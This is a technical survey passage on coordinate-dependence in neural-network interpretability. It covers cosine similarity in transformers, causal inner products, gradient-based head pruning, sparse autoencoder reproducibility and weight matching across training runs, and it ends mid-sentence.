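Researchers often use the cosine of the angle between two vectors to measure how similar their meanings are. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that this cosine can be arbitrary in a simple recommender system, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. If the training penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, we can stretch any coordinate for users and shrink it by the same factor for items without changing the predictions or the penalty. One choice of scales makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

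Penalizing the two matrices separately, as weight decay does, fixed the scales and left only rotations undetermined, so the cosines became unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

Cain measured the effect in two small image-classification networks by inserting an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and the matrix's inverse into the classifier that follows. This left every prediction unchanged.

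| | Digits (handwritten numbers) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a changed prediction | 0% | 0% |
| Average change in cosine between two images | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Overlap between each image's 10 nearest neighbours before and after | 0.721 | 0.723 |

The overlap score is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct images in the two lists combined. A score of 0.72 means that the lists share about 8.4 of their 10 images, so about 16% of each image's nearest neighbours changed, not roughly 28% as Cain describes.

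The effect grows as the matrix distorts the space more. When the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the CIFAR-10 images. A rotation did not change the cosines.

These experiments show that cosines depend on the coordinates, but not that training could just as easily have produced the distorted coordinates. If a nonlinearity comes before the inserted matrix, the earlier weights generally can't absorb the matrix. When they can't, the change of coordinates is a symmetry only of a network with an extra linear layer.

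### Where cosines are safe in a transformer

In a transformer, the exact symmetries at each location determine whether cosines are safe.

| Vectors being compared | Available coordinate changes | Do cosines stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations, reflections and one overall scale | Yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that preserve the all-ones direction, plus shifts along it | Only after subtracting each vector's average |
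| Normalized stream, after the gains | A separate scale for each coordinate | No |
| Queries or keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries or keys with RoPE | A rotation and a scale for each plane | No |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | No |
| GELU neurons | Reorderings | Yes |
| ReLU or SwiGLU neurons | Reorderings and a separate scale for each neuron | No |

Most comparisons between concept directions are made in the residual stream, so the objection to cosines does not apply to them. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, therefore recommend describing hidden states by their norms, cosines and angles between subspaces, which rotations preserve.

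In models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, the cosine between two residual stream vectors can change even when the model's output doesn't. We can add 10 to every entry of the position embeddings without affecting the output, because each LayerNorm subtracts the average. In a three-dimensional stream, this would turn (1, −1, 0) into (11, 9, 10) and (0, 1, −1) into (10, 11, 9), which raises the cosine between them from −0.5 to 0.99. Subtracting each vector's average before comparing them removes the effect of the shift.

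The normalization gains cause a similar problem. Rescaling a gain and compensating in the next matrices changes the cosines between the normalized vectors and between the weight vectors applied to them. At the final readout, this affects the unembedding vectors unless the model ties its embeddings. Folding the gains into the weights before comparing vectors prevents this rescaling from affecting the cosines.

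Cosines inside attention heads are unreliable even with RoPE. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have a cosine of 0. The first two coordinates form one plane and the last two form another. If we multiply the first plane by 3 in every key and divide it by 3 in every query, all the attention scores stay the same, but the cosine becomes 0.8.

This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity with other keys. Yao and colleagues point out that it could delete the keys of different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They dispute only that the cosines explain why the method works.

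They propose a measure that avoids the problem. For two keys, it is the average squared change in the attention score when one replaces the other:

$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(q^\top (k_1 - k_2)\big)^2\right]$$

The average is over the queries that the head produces. No symmetry inside the head changes any score $q^\top k$, so this distance is invariant.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles between its keys are facts about that model. But they argue that researchers need to show that the angles are stable across training runs before making a more general claim.

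Weight decay may make cosines reproducible if training brings the query and key matrices close to the smallest sum of squared entries that gives the same product. Without RoPE, the matrices at this minimum are unique up to a rotation, which preserves cosines. The cosines would still partly reflect the training penalty and not just the function the network computes.

Even a cosine that stays the same under all the symmetries in the table may describe the implementation rather than the function. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a simple example. Four ReLU neurons receive a point in the plane, and each responds to one direction (right, up, left or down). If we multiply each direction by its neuron's activation and add up the results, we get the original point back. This still works if we rotate all four directions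 by 45 degrees.

On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first network has the hidden states (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), whose cosine is 0. The second has (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), whose cosine is 0.5. Both networks compute the same function, but no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one into the other.

### Choosing an inner product

If the ordinary dot product isn't special, researchers can look for a better inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, developed one for the final readout. They start from the fact that the output probabilities don't change under

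$$\gamma(y) \to A\,\gamma(y), \qquad \lambda \to A^{-\top}\lambda$$

for any invertible matrix $A$. The converse also holds if the vectors are varied enough, as *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't single out the ordinary dot product.

In a transformer, normalization rules out most matrices $A$, but the gains alone still make the cosines between unembedding vectors ambiguous.

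Park, Choe and Veitch propose that two concepts should have perpendicular directions if they can vary independently. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. They also assume that these concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so learning that a random word is French gives no information about whether it refers to a woman. These assumptions lead them to a "causal inner product":

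$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

Here $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. If $A$ transforms the unembedding vectors, this matrix becomes $A\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)\,A^\top$, and the inner product stays the same because the changes cancel. The inverse of this matrix also converts a probe into a steering vector. For example, the average difference between the unembedding vectors of word pairs like "queen" and "king" is a probe for gender, and multiplying it by $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives a steering vector.

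Requiring independent concepts to be perpendicular doesn't determine a unique inner product. It leaves one free number for each dimension, or 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Park, Choe and Veitch set all these numbers to 1 for simplicity and say they have no principle for choosing their values.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports tests of the method on 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word. On similar prompts, it raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king". The vectors for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, except within groups such as verb forms or language pairs.

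Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that the perpendicular directions are a by-product of the method. Using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, which means changing coordinates so that their covariance becomes the identity. This pushes all the token vectors towards being perpendicular. High dimension has a similar effect, because the cosine between two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

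The researchers repeated experiments from the 2023 paper's sequel, on hierarchies of concepts, using categories that should have behaved differently. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", showed the same pattern as real ones. Real categories still showed it when the researchers replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

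The criticism shows that near-perpendicular concepts are weak evidence for this inner product. The groups of related concepts are also weak evidence, because even if all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the differences "German word minus French word" and "Spanish word minus French word" would have a cosine of 0.5 whenever they shared the French word.

In another of the 2023 tests, the researchers estimated each concept's direction with one word pair left out, then checked whether that pair pointed the same way. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random word pairs did, which we wouldn't expect from random unembedding vectors. This is good evidence that the concepts have consistent directions, but not that the causal inner product gives the right angles between them.

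Park, Nief and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2023 paper, have since found another weakness in the original method. Steering can change the probabilities of two words even when it keeps the odds between them constant, because each probability depends on the scores of all tokens. Dual steering avoids this problem by using the covariance under the model's current predictions instead of a fixed covariance for the whole vocabulary. The original method is still used, for example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

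### Gradient scores

The gradient of the loss also depends on how we write the weights. Suppose two weights affect the model only through their product, which is 6, and the loss rises at a rate of 5 per unit of the product. The table compares two pairs of weights with this product.

| | 2 × 3 | 1 × 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each weight | 15 and 10 | 30 and 5 |
| Length of the combined gradient | 18.0 | 30.4 |
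| Each weight times its gradient | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| Gradient for the product itself | 5 | 5 |

If we multiply an attention head's query weights by $c$ and divide its key weights by $c$, the attention scores stay the same, but the query gradient is divided by $c$ and the key gradient is multiplied by $c$. This matters because engineers use gradient size to decide which parts of a model they can remove.

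*Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that such rescalings can rank a model's heads in any order we like. If $a$ and $b$ are the squared lengths of a head's query and key gradients, its squared score after rescaling is

$$S(c)^2 = \frac{a}{c^2} + b\,c^2$$

When we rescale a head, its score has a minimum but no maximum. We can therefore rank the heads in any order by starting with the one we want lowest, rescaling the next until its score is higher, and so on. The proof assumes that no head has a zero gradient for its queries or keys, and that we can rescale each head separately. With grouped-query attention, the result applies to groups of heads that share keys.

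Kim tested the effect of rescaling on classifiers trained for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. In each of 66 audits, Kim rescaled the heads in one layer by different factors and compared the three "most important" heads, those with the largest gradients, before and after. No predicted label changed, but in the median audit only one of the three heads stayed the same. Private training shrinks an example's gradient when it is too large, and the rescaling changed whether this would happen for a median of 20.8% of examples.

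In another 14 audits, Kim removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients across the whole model. The largest difference was in an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The original and rescaled versions made identical predictions, but their rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. Pruning based on the original trained weights reduced accuracy to 50.92%, close to chance, while pruning based on the rescaled weights gave 94.84%.

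This is the most extreme result, and Kim chose the scale factors deliberately. In eight public models, balancing the paired matrices required factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. In 324 tests on one small model, the average overlap between the top three heads was 0.787 after mild rescaling and 0.512 after aggressive rescaling. Rankings from an unmodified model are therefore probably less arbitrary than the theorem alone implies. But some compression tools routinely rescale weights, so engineers who later prune a model can run into the problem by accident.

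Kim tested several alternatives to raw gradients:

- **Ablation:** remove each head and measure the effect on the output.
- **Weight times gradient:** multiply the length of each weight matrix by the length of its gradient, so that the scale factors cancel.
- **Balancing:** rescale each pair of matrices to equal length before calculating gradients.

Each of these selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. However, a general invertible matrix between the queries and keys could change the results of the last two.

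For products of two matrices, Kim derives a score that doesn't change when we insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between them. The score is the length of the gradient with respect to the product, counting only changes that preserve the product's rank. It applies to the product as a whole and doesn't rank the individual coordinates between the two matrices, because those depend on the choice of basis.

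After balancing, the scores identified the same heads for pruning in both versions of each model, but removing those heads could still reduce accuracy.

Kim cites a precedent from 2017, when Laurent Dinh and colleagues used function-preserving changes to the weights to question a popular theory about generalization. According to that theory, networks perform better on new data if training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. But flatness depends on the coordinates too. In the example with two weights, the loss's curvature with respect to the first weight is proportional to the square of the second, so rewriting 2 × 3 as 1 × 6 quadruples that curvature.

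### Which measurements survive which changes

The table below shows how common measurements respond when the coordinates of one space change and the surrounding weights compensate. Scaling multiplies each coordinate by its own positive factor. Some columns don't apply to every space. For example, rotation isn't a symmetry of neurons, so the rotation entry for ablation refers to a single coordinate of a linear space such as the residual stream. Whole-head patching replaces a head's output on one input with its output on another. Its entries refer to coordinate changes inside the head.

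| Measurement | Permutation | Scaling | Rotation | General invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one neuron or coordinate | Covariant (its number changes) | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent | Coordinate-dependent |
| Effect of whole-head patching | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Weights of a given probe | Covariant | Covariant | Covariant | Covariant |
| Scores of a given probe, translated by $D^{-\top}$ | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
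| Scores of a probe refitted with a length penalty | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent |
| Cosine between two activation vectors | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent |
| Norm of a weight matrix | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent |
| Norm of a weight matrix's gradient | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent |
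| Sparsity of a vector (its number of nonzero coordinates) | Invariant | Invariant | Coordinate-dependent | Coordinate-dependent |

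## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own features or one basis among many?

A vector with few nonzero coordinates usually stops being sparse when we rotate the axes, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions along which activations are sparse. An SAE is a small network, trained separately from the model, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret these directions hoping they are the concepts the model uses, but that hope is harder to justify if a different dictionary would have worked just as well.

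### The objective

For an activation vector $h$, an SAE computes

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of the code $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. There are usually many more latents than coordinates in $h$. In the original design, $\phi$ is ReLU, and training minimizes

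$$\sum_h \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latents and pushes most of them to zero. TopK SAEs, a newer design, have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents.

Sparsity makes individual latents meaningful. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that in a linear autoencoder without a sparsity penalty, rotating the code and the decoder together leaves every reconstruction unchanged. But rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) raises the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41. The penalty therefore gives the code a privileged basis, much as ReLU does for the neurons of an MLP.

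We can still reorder the latents, or make a latent's direction ten times longer and its code ten times smaller, without affecting the reconstruction. The rescaling lowers the penalty, so training could make the penalty arbitrarily small. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes two standard remedies: fixing the length of every direction at 1, or multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that both have the same solutions up to scale.

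### Which coordinate changes alter the dictionary?

If a rotation $R$ turns the residual stream, we can turn the SAE with it:

$$W_{\text{enc}} \to W_{\text{enc}} R^\top, \qquad W_{\text{dec}} \to R\, W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b_{\text{dec}} \to R\, b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder now computes $W_{\text{enc}} R^\top R h = W_{\text{enc}} h$, so the codes don't change. The error vector rotates but keeps its length, so the loss is also unchanged. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this for reorderings and sign flips of the stream's coordinates, but the proof only uses $R^\top R = I$, so it covers every rotation. The best dictionary therefore rotates with the activations, and its codes stay the same. Dorrell's analysis leads to the same conclusion, because once we solve for the best dictionary given the codes, the L1 objective depends only on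 the dot products of the mean-centered activations, which rotations preserve.

This applies to the best dictionary, not necessarily to the one a training run finds. Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, so training an SAE with Adam on rotated activations may lead to a different solution, just as changing the random seed can.

Stretching a coordinate is different because it changes which errors count most. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, French text produces (3, 0), computer code produces (0, 2), and both are equally common. Suppose also that the SAE has one latent, no biases and no penalty, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The table gives the total squared error on one example of each kind.

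| | Original | Rotated | Second coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| State on French text | (3, 0) | (1.8, −2.4) | (3, 0) |
| State on computer code | (0, 2) | (1.6, 1.2) | (0, 4) |
| Error if the latent represents French | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Error if the latent represents code | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Best direction | (1, 0), French | (0.6, −0.8), French | (0, 1), code |

The scale of a ReLU or SwiGLU neuron is arbitrary, so an SAE trained on the neurons could find a feature for French in one copy of the network and a feature for computer code in a rescaled copy that computes the same function. Real SAEs have thousands of latents but still leave some reconstruction error, and the scale of each neuron affects which concepts they leave out. The same problem affects SAEs trained on an attention head's output before the output matrix, where any invertible matrix can mix the coordinates.

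Training the SAE on what the layer adds to the residual stream avoids this, because the layer's last matrix cancels the change. In models with LayerNorm, we should also subtract each vector's average, because it doesn't affect the model's output.

An experiment on language models confirms that stretching matters in practice. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in 40 configurations, each with and without whitening the activations first. With ReLU SAEs, whitening raised the average accuracy of classifying texts using a single latent from 75.7% to 81.2%, but lowered the share of variance explained from 81.3% to 77.2%. TopK SAEs showed similar changes.

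Sarawatula and Klindt still measured errors in the original coordinates, so the best dictionary depended on how the activations were stretched. Measuring errors in the whitened coordinates would have removed this dependence, because whitening two copies of the activations that differ by an invertible matrix gives results that differ only by a rotation. But whitening also gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones.

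### One set of activations, many dictionaries

SAEs can learn different dictionaries even when the activation coordinates are fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, so the order of the latents didn't matter. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

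Only 30% of latents were shared between training runs for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents, the figure was 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

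Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. A single run can therefore miss directions that a researcher would consider meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the model uses.

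### How dictionaries can tie

Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct the vector (10, 0). It can do so perfectly in many ways:

| Directions | Code for each direction | Error | L1 penalty (with $\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 6.25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | 8.33 | 0 | 16.7 |

A TopK SAE that allows at least two active latents has the same loss for all three solutions, so which one it learns can depend on the random seed. With an L1 penalty, the first solution has the lowest loss.

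In models with massive activations, up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction of the residual stream. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that such ties affect the latents that seem most important. They ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, on average 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

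Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output also made the top latents much more reproducible.

The ranking is partly misleading. In the last row of the table, removing one of the two latents leaves (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67), which has a large second component that the original vector didn't have. Delisle and Tan found that this kind of broken cancellation could account for 88–100% of the average damage in four models. A latent can therefore seem important because removing it creates an error, even if the model doesn't use its direction.

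But ties along one direction explain only a small part of the instability. Even after Delisle and Tan separated out the dominant direction, only 44–68% of all latents had a match in another run.

### When is the answer unique?

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies to SAEs a classical condition for a vector's sparse code to be unique when the dictionary is already known. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, sums to zero. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no vector has two different codes with at most $m$ active latents each. Otherwise, subtracting one code from the other would give such a combination of at most $2m$ directions, and the spark would be at most $2m$.

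Three directions in a plane, no two of them parallel, have a spark of 3. A spark of 3 guarantees a unique code only when one latent is active at a time, which is why the vector (10, 0) could have several codes.

An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and it never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs will nonetheless have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign, under these conditions:

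1. Both reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
2. If we take the latents that are active on any two inputs, their directions are all close to perpendicular.
3. Latents appear in varied combinations, so that no two always occur together.
4. Within each combination, the sizes of the latents vary enough.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result that doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance. The proof still assumes that each activation contains few features and that their directions are nearly perpendicular.

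It isn't clear that language models meet these conditions. Nelson and colleagues generated artificial activations from 4,096 known directions and trained SAEs on them with several random seeds. Ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.606 between matched directions, while a version with a more powerful encoder reached 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, that version reached only 0.797, slightly below TopK's 0.813, although it reconstructed the activations more accurately. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training difficulties. Another possibility is that real activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions.

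Even a unique best dictionary could differ from the model's own features. Suppose a vector is the sum of two directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1, with codes $z_1$ and $z_2$. A single latent that points straight at the vector needs a code equal to its length, and

$$\lVert z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 \rVert \le z_1 + z_2$$

The single latent therefore has a lower L1 penalty unless the two directions are the same. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary grows, the best solution approaches one with a separate latent for each direction in which data points lie.

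This pressure also applies when one concept contains another. Every labrador is a dog, and Dorrell proves that "labrador" and "dog" cannot both be latents in an optimal dictionary unless their directions coincide. The penalty is lower if the dictionary has one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. The SAE would therefore split the general concept even if the model represents it. The proof concerns the L1 objective with an ideal encoder, but researchers have observed this kind of splitting in ordinary SAEs.

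### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 activations. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on ten times as many tokens (10 billion) still left about 8% of latents unstable. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

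The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller subspace than those of the stable latents. The main directions of this subspace in one run also fitted the unstable latents of other runs well, which suggests that different runs produce different axes for much the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They created 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space: 80 generic ones and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly, even though different runs found similar subspaces. Unstable latents therefore don't prove that there are no true features, since here the features existed but the SAEs didn't reliably recover their directions within the plane.

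In GPT-2 the evidence is less clear. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 460, or 60% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on a subspace this large is weak evidence about any particular concept. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable latents.

They found that unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing a random sample of unstable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Delisle and Tan's results seem to contradict this because they concern the few dozen latents at the top of the ranking, which a random sample can easily miss.

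### Methods that make different runs agree

Brzozowski and Chung improved stability by linking the encoder to the decoder. Suppose an activation is $\alpha$ times a latent's decoder direction $w_{\text{dec}}$, and no other latent is active. Ignoring biases, perfect reconstruction requires the encoder direction $w_{\text{enc}}$ to return $\alpha$:

$$w_{\text{enc}} \cdot (\alpha\, w_{\text{dec}}) = \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_{\text{enc}} \cdot w_{\text{dec}} = 1$$

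Their method, aligned training, enforces this for every latent. The constraint doesn't depend on the coordinates, because $w_{\text{enc}}$ is a reading direction and $w_{\text{dec}}$ is a writing direction. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained from different seeds became more alike. Reconstruction also improved, and the share of latents that were never active fell from about 20% to nearly zero in smaller ReLU SAEs. The constraint therefore steers training away from worse dictionaries as well as selecting among equally good ones. But these experiments can't show whether the resulting directions are the true ones.

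Agreement between runs can also be an artifact of the method. Brzozowski and Chung report that an earlier method, Archetypal SAEs, appeared stable only because every run started from the same initial directions.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best code for each activation, then updates the dictionary. ConSDL also corrects codes that the L1 penalty has made too small and penalizes latents that have similar directions and are active together.

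ConSDL almost perfectly recovered the known directions in all 16 artificial datasets, which had between 3,072 and 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions. On the largest dictionaries, even when all directions were equally common, the average cosine between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones was only 0.18. Across methods and datasets, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true dictionary at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. All these datasets were built from a true dictionary, so the correlations support using agreement as a sign of success only if such a dictionary exists.

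On four small vision and language models, ConSDL's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between runs, only about 2% higher than the best competing method. Its codes agreed 13% better than the best competitor's.

Two of the detailed results weaken the case that agreement between runs shows a dictionary has found the model's own features. In a test on the vision model CLIP, ConSDL without the penalty on similar latents had a higher average cosine similarity between runs than the full method (0.85 against 0.78), but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates. Agreement can therefore improve while the dictionary gets worse. The latents also changed with the size of the dictionary. One latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a dictionary four times as large, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Different seeds can agree at each size,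 but that agreement doesn't show which size matches the model's own concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE can find interpretable latents even in an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each sampled latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent was active. In larger models, the scores for trained and random weights were similar. In a control where every occurrence of a token had a new random embedding, the scores were close to chance.

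One explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network preserves some of this structure. A convincing description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned. The scores did not capture how the range of tokens a latent responds to varies with depth. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts.

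Stability across seeds is a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the descriptions of latents could still score highly. The stable latents in the trained model must therefore depend on structure that training created.

### Discovered features or a useful decomposition?

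The case that SAEs find the model's own features is strongest for these stable latents. They recur from different random starts, account for most of what the SAE reconstructs, and largely disappear when the model is untrained. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new dictionary from the most reproducible latents across several runs. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On this view, the unstable latents reflect the limits of current methods, and better methods such as ConSDL should reduce their number.

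The other view is that an SAE provides one useful set of coordinates among several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, argues that an SAE doesn't reveal a unique feature basis, and that its usefulness has to be tested. A direction can predict a concept and steer the model without belonging to a unique dictionary. This view fits the way concepts split as dictionaries grow. It also doesn't require SAE latents to be better units than neurons, and they weren't clearly better in the circuit experiments of Arora and colleagues.

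Seed experiments alone aren't enough to choose between these views, because they hold the training text, the objective and the dictionary size fixed, and any of these could make the same latent appear in every run. In the golden retriever example, a researcher who had trained only small dictionaries might have concluded that the model has one feature for the breed, or six if they had trained only large ones.

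## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same neurons and directions?

When two sparse autoencoders learn different features from the same model, the difference may come from the autoencoders. Researchers can avoid this problem by directly comparing the neurons of networks trained from different random seeds.

A control for this comparison is to rotate the second network's axes at random and match the neurons again. If training determined what a layer represents but picked its axes at random, the second network's axes would already be a random rotation of the first's, and another random rotation would not change how well the neurons match on average. If the neurons match better before the rotation than after it, the axes aren't arbitrary.

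Suppose two networks have the same two neurons, one for French and one for computer code, and that the French and code neurons are uncorrelated and vary equally. Each neuron has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in the other network. Rotating one network's activations by 45 degrees lowers this to 0.71. In a layer of 4,096 such neurons, after a random rotation, a neuron's best match in the other network would typically have a correlation below 0.1. Real neurons correlate with each other, so researchers have to measure the effect of a random rotation instead of calculating it.

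### Averaging two networks

Another way to compare networks is to average their weights. If both have similar neurons in the same order, the averaged network should work about as well as either original. If the order differs, averaging mixes unrelated neurons. For example, suppose we average the weights of the two-neuron network $y = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with those of a copy whose neurons are swapped. The result has two identical neurons, each with incoming weights (1, 0) and an outgoing weight of 1. On the input (3, 2), the averaged network outputs 6, while both original networks output −2.

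The loss barrier measures this damage along the straight line between two weight settings $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \lambda L(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda) L(\theta_B) \Big]$$

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits Jonathan Frankle and colleagues with first studying this property in 2020, and notes that it usually doesn't hold until researchers account for the model's symmetries.

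In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the neurons is enough to remove the barriers between networks trained with SGD. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a set of algorithms that search for such an order. One of them removed the barrier between image classifiers that used a modified ResNet design. But reordering left large barriers between transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) added the symmetries that earlier methods had left out.

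### How weight matching works

Weight matching pairs neurons that have similar incoming and outgoing weights. In the toy example, we can score each possible pair by adding the dot product of the incoming weights to the product of the outgoing weights:

| | Swapped copy's neuron 1 | Swapped copy's neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original neuron 1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Original neuron 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

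Keeping the order gives a total of −6, while swapping gives 14, so the algorithm swaps the neurons back. For larger layers, a standard method finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying every order.

In a transformer, the neurons' weights are written in the coordinates of the residual stream, which may differ between the two models. Theus and colleagues therefore match three things:

1. **The stream.** They collect the weights that read from and write to it in both models, and calculate the single rotation or reflection $O$ that brings the two sets closest together.
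2. **The neurons.** For each MLP, they look for the reordering $P$ that maximizes

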